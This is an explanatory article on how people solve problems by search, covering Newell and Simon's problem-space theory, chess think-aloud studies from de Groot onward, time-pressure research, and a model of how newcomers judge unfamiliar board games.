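# How people solve hard problems while examining few candidates, and whether general intelligence is search

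## What is search, and what counts as evaluating a candidate?

In psychology and computer science, search means solving a problem by generating possible steps or answers and judging them until one meets the goal. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote programs that solved problems this way and argued that people do much the same. Research on human problem solving still usually starts from their account.

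A computer that searches may go through millions of possibilities, whereas people seem to examine very few. A chess master thinking aloud over a move typically mentions a few dozen positions. Some writers conclude that human intelligence is not search, and others that it is very selective search. Both conclusions rest on counts of what people examine, but researchers have counted quite different things.

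### The problem space

Newell and Simon described a problem by its states, operators and goal, which together make up the problem space. A state is a situation the problem can be in. An operator is an action that changes one state into another, and the goal is a test that some states pass.

*Problem Solving and Learning* (Anderson, 1993) explains the idea with the Tower of Hanoi. In the three-disk version, the disks start on peg A, stacked from largest at the bottom to smallest at the top. The solver has to get all three to peg C, moving only the top disk of a pile each time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Each disk can be on any of three pegs, and size fixes the order on each peg, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 states. The operators are the legal moves. There are two at the start, because only the smallest disk can move, to either B or C. Most other states have three. The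 shortest solution takes seven moves.

According to Newell and Simon, people produce paths through the space as they go, by applying operators either with their hands or in imagination, so they do not need a map of all 27 states. Each state reached in thought, or in a program's search, is a node.

A problem can be hard for people even when its search space is small. The Tower of Hanoi has 81 states with four disks and 243 with five, yet Simon and Newell reported in *Human Problem Solving*, their 1971 survey of the theory, that most people find the five-disk puzzle very difficult. They took this as a sign of how little trial and error people can manage or will tolerate.

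They also distinguished the task environment, which is the problem as an all-knowing observer would describe it, from the problem space, which is one solver's representation of it. They admitted that they could explain only in fragments how a solver arrives at a representation. Four decades later, Ohlsson (2012) still called heuristic search through a problem space the central part of what the field knows about unfamiliar problems, but "seriously incomplete", because the theory did not explain where problem spaces and search strategies come from.

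### How the possibilities multiply

If every state has B options (B is called the branching factor) and the solver looks D steps ahead, there are B<sup>D</sup> different sequences to consider. In the three-disk puzzle, B is close to 3, so there are about 9 sequences of two moves and at most 3<sup>7</sup> = 2,187 sequences of seven. That is far more than the number of states, because many sequences revisit the same states. With ten options per state, six steps give a million sequences, while five options give 15,625.

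People cannot search all of a tree this size. Simon and Newell estimated from think-aloud records that a person goes through roughly ten states of knowledge a minute. At that pace, the 2,187 sequences would take over three and a half hours, even at only one step per sequence.

Much of the tree is unnecessary, however, because moving the same disk twice in a row never helps. One move or none would have had the same result. A solver who avoids such repeats has two options on the first move, one on the second, two on the third, and so on, which reduces the number of seven-move sequences to 16.

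That rule is safe because it never cuts off the shortest solution. Most useful rules lack this guarantee. A heuristic is a rule or estimate that steers search towards promising options without guaranteeing success, and search guided by heuristics is called heuristic search. The simplest heuristic is hill climbing, which means always choosing a step that makes the state look more like the goal. It gets stuck on the Tower of Hanoi because the shortest solution requires taking the small disk off peg C after putting it there. Anderson notes that people are very reluctant to take such backward steps.

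A good heuristic can remove nearly all the trial and error. Simon and Newell's example is a sum in which letters stand for digits, DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, with the hint that D is 5. Nine digits remain for nine letters, which makes 362,880 possible assignments. Simon and Newell estimated that someone testing five a minute would need a month. Many people solve it in ten minutes or less by working on whichever column leaves the fewest possibilities. Since 5 + 5 = 10, T is 0. The column in which O plus E gives O again works only if E is 0 or 9, and T is already 0, so E is 9. This method gives six letters, including T and E, without guessing, and leaves only the digits 2, 3 and 6 to place. Simon and Newell's subjects filled in the letters in roughly the order this method predicts, which is decent evidence that they were using it.

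### Means-ends analysis and the General Problem Solver

The General Problem Solver, a program that Newell and Simon's group developed from about 1957, relied on a heuristic called means-ends analysis. The program compared the current state with the goal, picked a difference between them, and looked for an operator that would reduce it. If something blocked the operator, the program made removing that obstacle a subgoal to reach first, and applied the same procedure to it.

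In the three-disk puzzle, the biggest difference at the start is that the large disk is on A and belongs on C, and the rest of the solution follows from that difference.

| Move | Disk | From and to | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small | A to C | The large disk cannot move until the middle disk is on B, and the small disk is on top of the middle one |
| 2 | Middle | A to B | This uncovers the large disk |
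| 3 | Small | C to B | The large disk needs an empty peg C |
| 4 | Large | A to C | The biggest difference is gone |
| 5 | Small | B to A | The middle disk now has to reach C, and the small disk is on top of it |
| 6 | Middle | B to C | The middle disk is in place |
| 7 | Small | A to C | The goal test succeeds |

Hill climbing fails at move 3 because the move leads away from the goal. Means-ends analysis allows the move because clearing peg C is a subgoal.

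People talk in much the same way when they solve such puzzles. Anderson quotes someone working on a larger tower, who reasons that disk 4 has to go to the third post, disk 3 is in the way and must go to the second, and disk 1 is in the way there, so disk 1 goes to the third. Newell and Simon found the pattern in daily life too. In their example, a parent who wants to get a child to nursery school needs the car, a battery for the car, a repair shop for the battery, and a telephone to reach the shop. Anderson regards means-ends analysis as the main human method, though not the only one. By 1971 Simon and Newell had come to see it as a special case of using whatever structure a problem has to decide where to look next.

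### The heuristic search hypothesis

Newell and Simon gave the idea its best-known form in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, published in 1976. They treat a problem as a test for solutions plus a generator that produces candidates to test. A chess player can recognise checkmate, for instance, but nobody has a generator that produces only winning moves.

Newell and Simon's heuristic search hypothesis is about physical symbol systems, by which they meant any machine, living or built, that stores physical patterns standing for things and has processes for changing those patterns. Such a system represents solutions as symbol structures and solves problems by "generating and progressively modifying symbol structures until it produces a solution structure". Because time and processing power are limited, the system has to use information about the problem to decide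 what to generate next. They offered the hypothesis as an empirical generalisation, open to refutation, and compared it with the doctrine that living things consist of cells.

The hypothesis does not require a lot of search. One of Newell and Simon's examples is the equation AX + B = CX + D. A solver could try numbers for X until one worked. A better solver subtracts CX from both sides, then B, and then divides by A − C. Each step modifies the previous expression and brings it closer to the form X = something. The branching factor is 1 and no step is wrong, yet Newell and Simon still counted this as search, if a peculiar case. They concluded that the amount a system searches is not a measure of its intelligence. In their view, something is a problem because of the search it would take a solver who did not know better.

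### Two senses of the word

The algebra example is awkward because the word "search" has a narrow and a broad sense, and people who disagree about human intelligence often have different ones in mind. Both senses appear in a 2022 online forum exchange about whether trained AI systems search internally. Ivan Vendrov's essay *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* uses the narrow sense, defining search as "a process that evaluates a number of candidates before returning the best one". Under this definition, the more candidates a process evaluates, the more search-like it is. A program that compares many routes before choosing one clearly counts as search. A thermostat clearly doesn't, because it reacts to the temperature without comparing anything.

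John Wentworth, replying to him, used the broad sense, in which search is any process that takes a goal from a wide class of goals and returns a plan that meets it, however the process works inside. A method that covers a wide class therefore counts as search even if it compares almost no candidates. A stored list of answers to a handful of questions does not count, because it covers too few problems.

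Newell and Simon's hypothesis requires the solver to build up a solution by generating and changing structures, which the broad sense of search does not require, but it doesn't require a choice among several candidates, as the narrow sense does. Solving the equation is search by their definition and barely search by Vendrov's. The number of candidates people examine therefore matters a great deal to whether human thought is search in the narrow sense, and much less to whether it is search in the broad sense.

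### Four things a researcher may count

Suppose someone works out the three-disk puzzle in her head. She imagines moving the small disk to B, the middle disk to C, and the small disk on top of the middle one. The large disk can then only go to B, which is the wrong peg, so she returns to the start. This time she imagines moving the small disk to C first, and follows the seven moves in the table to the end. How many candidates has she examined?

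Counting complete solutions, the answer is one, since the abandoned line never got that far. Counting states visited in thought gives ten, three on the abandoned line and seven on the good one. Counting the options she noticed at the first step gives two. (In chess, researchers call a move that is playable at once in the position on the board a base move, to keep it apart from moves that a player reaches only by looking ahead.)

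Nobody knows how many computations she made without being aware of them. A program could follow her route and test all three disks against both other pegs at each of the nine states it moved on from, for a total of 54 checks. A program with a different design would make fewer, and neither number need match the number of computations she made.

Even counting states requires care, because visiting a state is different from evaluating it. A candidate evaluation is one judgement of how good a possible move, state or solution is. Our solver visited ten states but judged only two, the dead end and the finished tower. Newell and Simon pointed out that a chess program searches to evaluate moves rather than to produce proposed solutions. A player who follows one move through twenty imagined positions has visited twenty nodes but may have judged only one candidate.

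### Counting from what people say

The older of the two main methods is the think-aloud protocol, a transcript of what someone says while solving a problem. The researcher reconstructs the steps from the transcript. The work is slow, so classic studies relied on one or a few people.

Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, automated most of this work. They had 640 people think aloud while playing the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. A language model then turned each transcript into a graph. Each node is the set of numbers still available, so adding 2 and 3 takes a player from the node 2, 3, 4 and 5 to the node 4, 5 and 5. Counting the nodes gives the number of states a player mentioned, which is an estimate of the number they visited in thought.

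Thinking aloud seems to slow people down. Those who did it took 125 seconds per problem on average, against 118 for a comparison group not told to talk. They solved 49% of the problems, against 53% for the comparison group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The same problems were hard for both groups, and a review of 94 earlier studies found no evidence that thinking aloud alters behaviour. So the main worry about the method is probably not that talking changes how people think.

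Omission is a bigger problem. Wurgaft and colleagues discarded 1,240 of their 6,400 trials because the recordings contained nothing relevant to the task, even though the software prompted people who fell silent. Speech is also a coarse record of thought. At Simon and Newell's rate of ten states a minute, six seconds pass between one state and the next. They estimated that moving a symbol into or out of short-term memory takes about 200 milliseconds, so about thirty such operations could fit in each gap.

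Two of the researchers coded 50 trials by hand, and their codes matched each other better than they matched the language models' codes. More fundamentally, the method assumes that people are searching, as Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge. It turns every transcript into a search graph, whatever the person was doing, so a graph with few nodes can show that someone mentioned few states, but not that search is the right description of what they did.

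An option that appears in a transcript may also have had no influence on the choice, and the transcript alone cannot show whether it did. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, using language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The models played four-in-a-row, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns. The researchers extracted the tree of moves each model had written down and tried to predict its choice, once from the whole tree and once from only the positions one move ahead. The one-move prediction was more accurate for every model they analysed. On turns where only one of the two predictions was right, it was the one-move prediction 1,236 times and the whole-tree prediction 512 times. The models had written out deeper lines but mostly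 not used them. Earlier work on people playing the same game found the reverse, so this result is not evidence that looking further ahead has no influence on people's choices.

### Counting from what people choose

The other method uses people's choices instead of what they say. The researcher writes a program that plays the same game, with adjustable settings for how it values positions and how much it searches. For every position the person faced, the program gives each move a value and turns the values into probabilities. Under the usual rule, two moves worth 2 and 1 get probabilities in the ratio e<sup>2</sup> to e<sup>1</sup>, or about 73% and 27%. The researcher then adjusts the settings to make the person's actual moves as probable as possible, and uses the fitted settings to estimate how much the person searched.

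This method can detect computations that people couldn't report, because it doesn't depend on speech. In four-in-a-row, it gives much higher counts than transcripts usually do. Chen and colleagues cite a fitted model by van Opheusden and colleagues (2023), which estimated that people look four to six plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player). *People use fast, goal-directed simulation to reason about novel games* (2024) reports that, in the same line of work, expert players were well described by a program that ran an average of 636 rounds of search per move. In each round, the program picks a node, adds the positions that can follow it, and updates its values. Talking through 636 states at ten a minute would take a person more than an hour.

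The figure of 636 candidates describes the program's search and doesn't show that experts examine that many without noticing. If the program evaluated positions better, it might choose the same moves after far fewer rounds, so the estimate depends on how well the researcher's program evaluates positions. People's moves also often don't reveal how much they searched, because searches of different depths can lead to the same move. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025), Collins and colleagues compared a model that looks one step ahead with one that looks three steps ahead. The shallower model fitted people slightly better overall, but the difference largely disappeared towards the end of a game.

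## How many moves do chess players examine before choosing?

Most of the evidence that experts examine few options comes from chess, and most of the chess research builds on one 1946 study by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot. He asked some of the world's best players to think aloud about an unfamiliar position, and they rarely mentioned more than a hundred positions before choosing a move. Other researchers have since repeated the experiment with more players, weaker players and harder positions, and their counts vary much more than people usually report.

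### De Groot's experiment

De Groot asked each player to find the best move for White, as in a competition game, without touching the pieces. Nobody took longer than 28 minutes. De Groot wrote down what the players said and used his notes to work out how many positions each had mentioned, how many base moves they had considered and how far ahead they had looked.

Most of his results come from a single position, which he labelled A, where White can get a winning game by taking a knight with a bishop. A player who can judge the resulting positions correctly needs to look at most nine plies ahead to see this.

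Chess players have a numerical rating, named after its inventor, Arpad Elo. The average competitive player has about 1500 points, and someone rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to win about three games in four. Grandmasters generally have more than 2500. The system did not exist in 1946, but Elo later estimated that de Groot's grandmasters had peaked between 2560 and 2690. De Groot compared them mainly with Experts, a class of players rated roughly 2000 to 2200.

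*Chess Players' Thinking Revisited* (Gobet, 1998) reprints the results for position A. Five grandmasters mentioned an average of 35.0 positions and considered 4.2 base moves, and their deepest lines averaged 6.8 plies. Five Experts mentioned an average of 30.8 positions and considered 3.4 base moves, and their deepest lines averaged 6.6 plies. Yet the grandmasters chose far better moves, averaging 4.8 to the Experts' 2.6 on Gobet's scale, which runs from 0 for a losing move to 5 for the winning one.

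The grandmasters also decided sooner, after 9.6 minutes on average compared with 12.8. De Groot concluded that the main difference was what players saw when they first looked at the board. In his view, Max Euwe, a former world champion, understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

De Groot's main comparison included no novices, though people often cite his study as comparing experts with novices. His Experts were about 600 rating points above the average competitive player. He also tested a few weaker club players, but Gobet found only two of their transcripts suitable for comparison. We therefore can't conclude from these data that beginners search as much as grandmasters do.

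### The same position with 48 players

Gobet collected his own data in 1986, when he gave position A to Swiss players at the end of a project on another subject. He recruited 51 men and dropped three who already knew the position. The other 48 formed four groups of 12, which were Masters (rated 2200 to 2450), Experts (2000 to 2200), Class A players (1800 to 2000) and Class B players (1600 to 1800). They heard de Groot's instructions in French or German and had up to 30 minutes. Gobet taped them and turned each transcript into a graph of the moves the player mentioned.

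In one transcript, a 24-year-old Expert spent two minutes describing the position before he followed any line of play. Then he imagined taking a knight with his bishop, Black's bishop taking back, his own knight moving to the centre, and two different retreats for the black bishop, which count as five positions. Eleven more passages, some only one move long, brought his total to 52 in 13 minutes.

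The total includes positions he returned to and four points where he let one side skip its turn to see what the other might do. He considered eight base moves, none of which was the winning capture, and chose a pawn move that Gobet rated 1 out of 5. He examined about as many positions as the average Master, so we can tell little from such a count about whether a player is examining the right moves.

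The averages for both samples are below. Gobet calculated the figures for de Groot's Masters and class players from two transcripts each, so they are rough.

| Group | Players | Positions mentioned | Base moves | Minutes | Quality of chosen move (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Groot, grandmasters | 5 | 35.0 | 4.2 | 9.6 | 4.8 |
| De Groot, Masters | 2 | 93.0 | 8.0 | 16.5 | 4.0 |
| De Groot, Experts | 5 | 30.8 | 3.4 | 12.8 | 2.6 |
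| De Groot, class players | 2 | 43.0 | 6.0 | 22.0 | 3.0 |
| Gobet, Masters | 12 | 58.0 | 3.2 | 11.3 | 4.6 |
| Gobet, Experts | 12 | 58.3 | 4.8 | 14.9 | 3.3 |
| Gobet, Class A | 12 | 56.8 | 6.5 | 18.5 | 2.3 |
| Gobet, Class B | 12 | 33.9 | 4.8 | 16.7 | 2.5 |

The top three Swiss groups mentioned almost exactly the same number of positions. Class B players mentioned fewer, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Individual players differed greatly, with one Class A player mentioning 4 positions and one Master mentioning 177.

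With so much variation, an experiment of this size could easily miss a real difference. The Masters mentioned 24 more positions than the Class B players, with a margin of error of about 32 in either direction, based on the variance Gobet reported. His data are therefore compatible both with no difference and with Masters mentioning more than twice as many positions as Class B players.

Masters mentioned an average of 4.8 positions a minute over an average of 11.3 minutes, which gives about 54 positions, close to the 58 that Gobet counted. Class B players averaged 3.4 positions a minute over 16.7 minutes, which would give 57, but their average total was 34. One or two very fast players probably pulled up Class B's average rate, since only two people in the whole sample went above eight positions a minute. Dividing Class B's average total by its average time gives about two positions a minute,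 which suggests that the typical Class B player was much slower than the typical Master. However, Gobet's test of the rates found no significant difference.

### Fewer first moves, slightly longer lines

Gobet found that Masters considered significantly fewer base moves than Class A players, averaging 3.2 compared with 6.5. Seven of the twelve Masters considered three or fewer, while five of the twelve Class A players considered between nine and eleven. No other pair of groups differed reliably. Class B players averaged 4.8, fewer than Class A players, so the number does not simply fall as players improve.

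Stronger players also looked further ahead on average. Gobet measured this by averaging the length of the longest line in each passage of a transcript. The averages were 5.0 plies for Masters, 4.6 for Experts, 3.7 for Class A and 2.9 for Class B. The effect of skill was significant overall, but only Masters and Class B clearly differed from each other.

The length of the longest line a player followed did not vary reliably with skill. A Class A player followed the deepest line, at 23 plies, while no Master went beyond 14. Gobet suggests that this player did not know when to stop because he could not judge the positions he was imagining until so few pieces were left that the outcome was obvious.

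Masters also chose significantly better moves than both class groups. They spent significantly less time studying the position before they started to follow lines of play, 1.1 minutes compared with 4.2 minutes for Class B.

Players often went back to a move they had already analysed, a habit de Groot called progressive deepening. Masters usually did so straight away, returning to the same move in the next passage 4.9 times on average, compared with 1.7 times for Class B players. Class A players were more likely to try another move before returning to the first, which they did 3.7 times on average, compared with 1.1 times for Masters. The differences in these averages were not statistically significant, but both patterns were statistically reliable when Gobet used each player's highest count for any one move.

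A typical Master in Gobet's sample followed about nine lines, starting from about three base moves, and mentioned about six positions per line. Gobet and Charness (2006), in *Expertise in Chess*, estimate that masters can narrow the choice to three or four plausible moves at each point. A player who examined four such moves at every step for five plies would visit 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,364 positions, more than twenty times the Masters' average.

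A chess Master examines about 58 candidates if every position he mentions counts as one, but only about three if we count just the moves he could play. Choosing among three moves is not much of a search in the narrow sense of the word. However, Masters considered most of the 58 positions while examining those three moves, so they did not simply play the first move that occurred to them.

### Holding's objection

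In 1985, the psychologist Dennis Holding argued that researchers had overemphasized pattern recognition and underemphasized search. He thought that strong players search further ahead than weak ones and that de Groot had tested too few people to detect the difference.

De Groot's grandmasters mentioned about four more positions than his Experts, but with five players in each group and the spread that Gobet lists, the margin of error on that difference is about 31 positions. Even if grandmasters in general mentioned twice as many positions as Experts, an experiment like this might not detect it.

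De Groot's choice of players was another weakness, because even his weaker group was strong. In 1981, Neil Charness tested players rated from 1284 to 2004 and found that average depth rose by about half a ply for every 200 rating points. Gobet's Swiss data gave almost the same figure, 0.6 ply. The relationship seems real but small. Two players 600 points apart would differ by less than two plies (one move by each side).

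Charness suggested that search depth increases up to Expert level and then levels off. He followed one Canadian player for nine years, as the player's rating rose from about 1600 to about 2300, and found no significant increase in depth. This is weak evidence against Holding, because a gain of half a ply per 200 points would have added less than two plies, which a study of one person could easily miss.

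Some very strong players even seem to search less. In 1990, Pertti Saariluoma gave players ten minutes for positions that called for a tactical solution. Those rated around 2200 mentioned the most positions, 52 on average, and looked 5.1 moves ahead. His international master and his grandmaster averaged 23 positions and 3.6 moves. (International master is the title just below grandmaster.)

Gobet's explanation is that players first learn which moves tend to go with which patterns, so they search faster and deeper. Later they learn to judge positions at sight, so they have less reason to keep searching. That would account for both the rise and the fall in how much players search, but the fall Saariluoma found is based on very few people.

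In 1982, Holding and Reynolds showed chess players partly random positions for eight seconds. The stronger players did not remember them any better than the weaker ones, so they had no obvious advantage in recognising patterns. After a few minutes of thought, however, the stronger players still chose better moves. Holding took this as evidence that chess skill does not depend on familiar patterns.

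Schultetus and Charness repeated the experiment in 1999 and tested memory again after the players had chosen their moves. This time, the stronger players remembered the positions better. Gobet and Charness argue that they had formed new patterns while thinking. That may be right, but the result is still a problem for the recognition account, because the stronger players needed those few minutes of thought to gain their advantage.

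### Harder positions lead to more search

Position A may be too easy to reveal how much a strong player can search. Nine plies are enough to solve it, and a player who has found a winning move has little reason to keep searching. Gobet thought this might explain the shallow search he found among Masters.

Campitelli and Gobet (2004) tested players on complex positions. Skill had a strong effect on all three of their measures: the number of positions examined, the depth of search and the number of positions examined per minute. Strong masters' values were much higher than in earlier studies, sometimes ten times higher. A tenfold increase would raise the average for de Groot's grandmasters from 35 positions to 350. Campitelli and Gobet concluded that earlier researchers had "vastly underestimated" how much experts can search.

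Campitelli (2003), in *Cognitive and neuronal bases of expertise*, describes a similar think-aloud experiment. He included de Groot's position C so that he could compare results, and chose two more positions because they require a lot of looking ahead. These were a composed endgame that mainly requires wide search, with many alternatives to consider, and a position from a grandmaster game that mainly requires deep search. Only four players took part, one at each level from Class B to grandmaster, and they had 30 minutes for each position. With so few players, the experiment is better evidence of what a strong player can do than of how strong players differ from weak ones in general.

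These results suggest that "a few dozen positions" describes what good players examine when the position is not very demanding, rather than a limit on human thinking. Chassy and Gobet (2011) similarly conclude in *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* that experts rely mostly on recognition when a position is simple or time is short, and search extensively when a position is complex and they have time.

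Search speed doesn't seem to have a fixed limit either. Gobet suggested in 1998 that people may be unable to examine more than about eight problem states a minute. In *Expertise in complex decision making* (2011), Connors, Burns and Campitelli repeated de Groot's procedure with 22 players and two positions. The grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the Experts and Class A players, and both groups searched substantially faster than players in earlier studies. The much higher rates reported by Campitelli and Gobet are also hard to reconcile with a limit of eight a minute.

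Even so, Connors and colleagues found that their results supported de Groot's overall conclusions and matched the predictions of pattern recognition models. The number of positions players examine varies with the task and the period. De Groot's broader claim that search alone does not explain why grandmasters choose better moves has held up better.

### How much does search contribute to strength?

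Gobet tried to separate the contribution of search from that of other abilities statistically. Players' ratings accounted for 29.2% of the variation in the quality of the moves they chose. After he controlled for the number of positions players mentioned and their average and maximum search depth, ratings still accounted for 17.6%. So strong players have some advantage that these measures of search do not capture.

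It may be pattern recognition, but Gobet did not measure that directly. The measures of search are also incomplete, because they cover only what players said aloud. In his data, players who looked further ahead on average did tend to choose better moves.

Games played under time pressure provide a more direct test. A player with less time can examine fewer positions, but recognising a familiar pattern takes very little time. If strong players owe their strength mainly to search, time pressure should make them much weaker.

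Campitelli showed four players 49 difficult problems for five seconds each, then gave them another five seconds to name the first move of the solution. The grandmaster solved 23, the international master 18, the Expert 4 and the Class B player 2. The strong players had a large advantage even with hardly any time to search. But the grandmaster missed more than half of the problems, which suggests that even he needed to search to solve those.

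In 1996, Gobet and Herbert Simon studied a less artificial case: world champion Garry Kasparov's simultaneous matches against teams of four to eight masters and grandmasters. He had far less time per move than usual. Including four matches added later, his median result corresponded to a rating of 2682, and the middle half of his results spanned about 200 points. Gobet and Simon considered the loss in playing strength small, since he would still have ranked among the half-dozen best players in the world.

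Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, dispute that Kasparov lost only a little strength when hurried. They put the loss at 100 rating points, which they say would have dropped him to around tenth place. By the standard Elo formula, a player 100 points stronger than his opponent can expect to score about 64%. The hurried Kasparov was therefore at a clear disadvantage, but his play declined far less than one would expect if he had depended on search alone.

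In 2003, Chabris and Hearst compared games that top grandmasters had played at different speeds. The players had about three minutes per move in classical games and less than 30 seconds in rapid games. A computer program checked each move and generally counted it as a blunder if it was at least one and a half pawns worse than the best move available. The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in classical games and 6.85 in rapid games. When they played at about the rapid speed without seeing the board, they made 7.63, which was not reliably different from the rapid figure.

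Chabris and Hearst called the difference between classical and rapid games substantial and concluded that looking ahead matters. Gobet, in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. In rapid games, players had less than a sixth of the usual time but made only 36.5% more blunders. A master game lasts about 38 moves, so the increase is roughly from one blunder every five games to one every four.

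Neither side can settle the matter with these figures, because nobody knows how many blunders would count as a lot. Suppose players rated 300 points below the grandmasters make seven blunders per 1,000 moves in classical games. Then rapid play would have lowered the grandmasters' performance by about 300 points, at least by this measure, and search would look very important. If those weaker players make twenty, the drop would be minor. Gobet points out that Chabris and Hearst had no such comparison. He also notes that the program detected only gross errors, while top players often lose through an accumulation of small ones.

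Van Harreveld and colleagues compared players of different strengths, using games from an online chess server with various time limits and games from world championship matches. In both, the difference in skill between two players predicted the result less well when they had less time. If strong players depended on recognition more than weak players do, short time limits should have helped them, and skill should have predicted results at least as well as it did in longer games. They concluded that slow processes such as search are at least as important for strong players as for weak ones.

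This is probably the best evidence that search contributes to strength at all levels. But people in a hurry also make careless moves or run out of time, which makes results more random. That would weaken the link between skill and winning even if strong players relied mainly on recognition. The finding does rule out the simple idea that losing time hurts weaker players badly but barely affects strong ones.

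Allowing extra time raises a different problem, because players decide how much of it to use. In Gobet's Swiss data, those who thought longer tended to choose slightly worse moves, after he controlled for how deeply they searched. Players who can't find a good move naturally take longer, so this doesn't show that thinking longer made their choices worse.

People also seem to think longer in positions where thinking is more useful. Russek and colleagues (2025) worked out how much a deep search would improve on a shallow one in different chess positions, and found that players took longer when the improvement was larger. An average over many positions therefore mixes moves that needed little search with moves that needed a lot.

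Researchers still disagree about whether experts plan further ahead, partly because chess is too complicated for precise estimates of depth. Van Opheusden and colleagues therefore used four-in-a-row in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), and found that depth increased with expertise.

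## How many possibilities do people examine in games they have rarely or never played?

Chess players have years of practice, which may be why they can choose a good move after examining so few. People who have just learned the rules of a game can't rely on familiar positions, so they might examine more possibilities than experts do, or fewer because they don't know where to look.

In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (*Nature*, July 2026), Collins and colleagues tested more than 1,000 people across 121 board games that were new to them. They concluded that people mostly look only one move ahead in a new game. On a large board, though, someone who compares every possible move may have up to a hundred to consider. Players with more practice at four-in-a-row seem to look further ahead, and the program researchers use to describe their play runs hundreds of rounds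 of search per move.

### Judging, playing and predicting

In all 121 games, two players take turns placing pieces on a grid, and the result depends on who first gets a certain number in a row. The boards ranged from a single row of five squares to a 10 × 10 grid, and three games had infinite boards. Some games ruled out diagonal lines or let one player start with two pieces. In misère games, the first player to complete a line loses. Almost all the games were new to the participants, but most people had played tic-tac-toe, so they had some relevant experience.

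In the judging study, 238 people read the rules of ten games, plus tic-tac-toe, and thought about each for at least a minute without playing it. They estimated the chance of a draw and the first player's chance of winning if there was no draw. The researchers combined the two answers into an expected payoff for the first player, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. For example, if someone expected 20% of games to end in a draw and the first player to win 70% of the rest, the payoff would be 0.8 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.32. Another 246 people judged how much fun the games would be.

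For the playing study, 302 people played each other in 40 of the games and tic-tac-toe. Each person played five new games once, with no time limit and a bonus of 50 cents per win. Another 314 people then watched recordings of these matches. The recordings paused at three points, and the viewers spread five clicks over the squares where they thought the player should move next.

### How the Intuitive Gamer works

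Collins and colleagues compared people's answers with a program they call the Intuitive Gamer. To choose a move, it gives every empty square a score with three parts:

- **Progress.** A move that makes a line of *n* of the player's own pieces earns 2<sup>n</sup> points, provided the line still has room to become a winning one. If four in a row wins, making two in a row earns 4 points and making three earns 8. A winning line counts as one piece longer, so it earns 2<sup>5</sup> = 32.
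- **Blocking.** Stopping the opponent from making a line usually earns a little less than making the same line oneself. Preventing a line of three, for instance, earns 2<sup>2.5</sup>, or about 5.7 points.
- **Position.** A move earns between 1 and 2 points depending on how close it is to the centre.

The program picks a move at random, with probabilities computed from the totals by the exponential rule described earlier. A move whose total is two points higher than another's is about seven times as likely to be picked. The program never examines the opponent's possible replies.

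The program judges a whole game by playing against itself about six times and averaging the results. If the first player wins four times, loses once and draws once, the payoff is (4 − 1) / 6 = 0.5.

The estimate of six playthroughs per person comes from how much people's answers differed. Someone who imagined only one playthrough would have answered −1, 0 or 1, while people who each imagined hundreds would have given nearly the same answer. The actual disagreement best matched five to seven playthroughs each, or about four if the program could stop a playthrough early.

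This estimate assumes that people disagree only because their imagined games happen to turn out differently. They probably also differ in which moves they find attractive and in how they use the answer scale, which would make six an underestimate. Participants could also try moves on a practice board. They started an average of 1.6 games there for each game they judged, but they may have imagined others without using the board.

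### How well it predicts people

The Intuitive Gamer explained 81% of the variation in people's average payoff judgements across games. No model could have done much better, because half the participants' averages explained only 82% of the variation in the other half's.

The table compares it with three other programs. The Random Gamer picks any legal move. The Expert Gamer looks further ahead and scores the whole board instead of only the lines that a new piece affects. Monte Carlo tree search, a standard method in game-playing AI, plays out thousands of random games to find which moves tend to win. Collins and colleagues measured the number of positions evaluated in 41 of the games.

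| Program | How far it looks ahead | Positions evaluated per move | Variation in payoff judgements explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Gamer | Not at all | None | 47% |
| Intuitive Gamer | One ply | 57 | 81% |
| Expert Gamer | About five plies | 31,418 | 65% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | To the end of random games | 523,297 | 60% |

The Intuitive Gamer therefore matches people better than the Expert Gamer while evaluating roughly 1/500 as many positions. The two programs differ in both depth and scoring, so this comparison alone can't show that depth makes the difference. But a version of the Intuitive Gamer that looked three plies ahead also matched people's judgements less well, which suggests that depth matters by itself.

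Looking only one ply ahead makes people's judgements less accurate, but still much better than chance. Collins and colleagues could work out the result under perfect play for 78 of the games. For 69% of these, people correctly judged whether the result was a win for the first player, a win for the second or a draw. The Intuitive Gamer got 75% right, the Expert Gamer 92% and the Random Gamer 57%.

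The Intuitive Gamer also predicted people's moves best. It typically gave the moves people made about 1.7 times the probability that the Expert Gamer did, and about twice the probability that random play would give. It was the best of these three models for 37 of the 41 games and 259 of the 302 players. Still, only doubling the probability from random play leaves much about people's choices unexplained.

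In the predicting study, the Expert Gamer matched the viewers' clicks worse than random guessing. It often put nearly all its probability on a few strong moves that don't occur to newcomers. In positions it rated as lost, it sometimes spread its probability over the whole board, while people still tried to block.

Part of the Expert Gamer's poor fit may therefore come from favouring its top moves too strongly, rather than from how deeply it searches. Collins and colleagues checked this by varying how strongly the programs favoured their top moves. At most settings, the Intuitive Gamer still contributed most to the best mixture of programs.

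The Intuitive Gamer did less well in several situations:

- It predicted moves poorly in misère games, where making progress towards a line is the wrong thing to do.
- It also did relatively badly in tic-tac-toe, where most players are not newcomers.
- On crowded boards, people sometimes missed a winning or blocking move that the program was almost certain to play.
- Its estimates of how often games would end in a draw were much more extreme than people's.

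The program's scoring also suits this family of games particularly well. Collins and colleagues chose it based on earlier research and their own experience of such games, and their model doesn't explain how a newcomer would come up with it. They say it is an open question whether similarly simple rules would work for chess or Go.

### One move ahead can mean a hundred candidates

The Intuitive Gamer scores every legal move before choosing one. On an empty 10 × 10 board, it scores 100 moves, then 99 on the next turn. In the five 10 × 10 games that Collins and colleagues measured, the program scored between 78 and 97 moves per turn on average.

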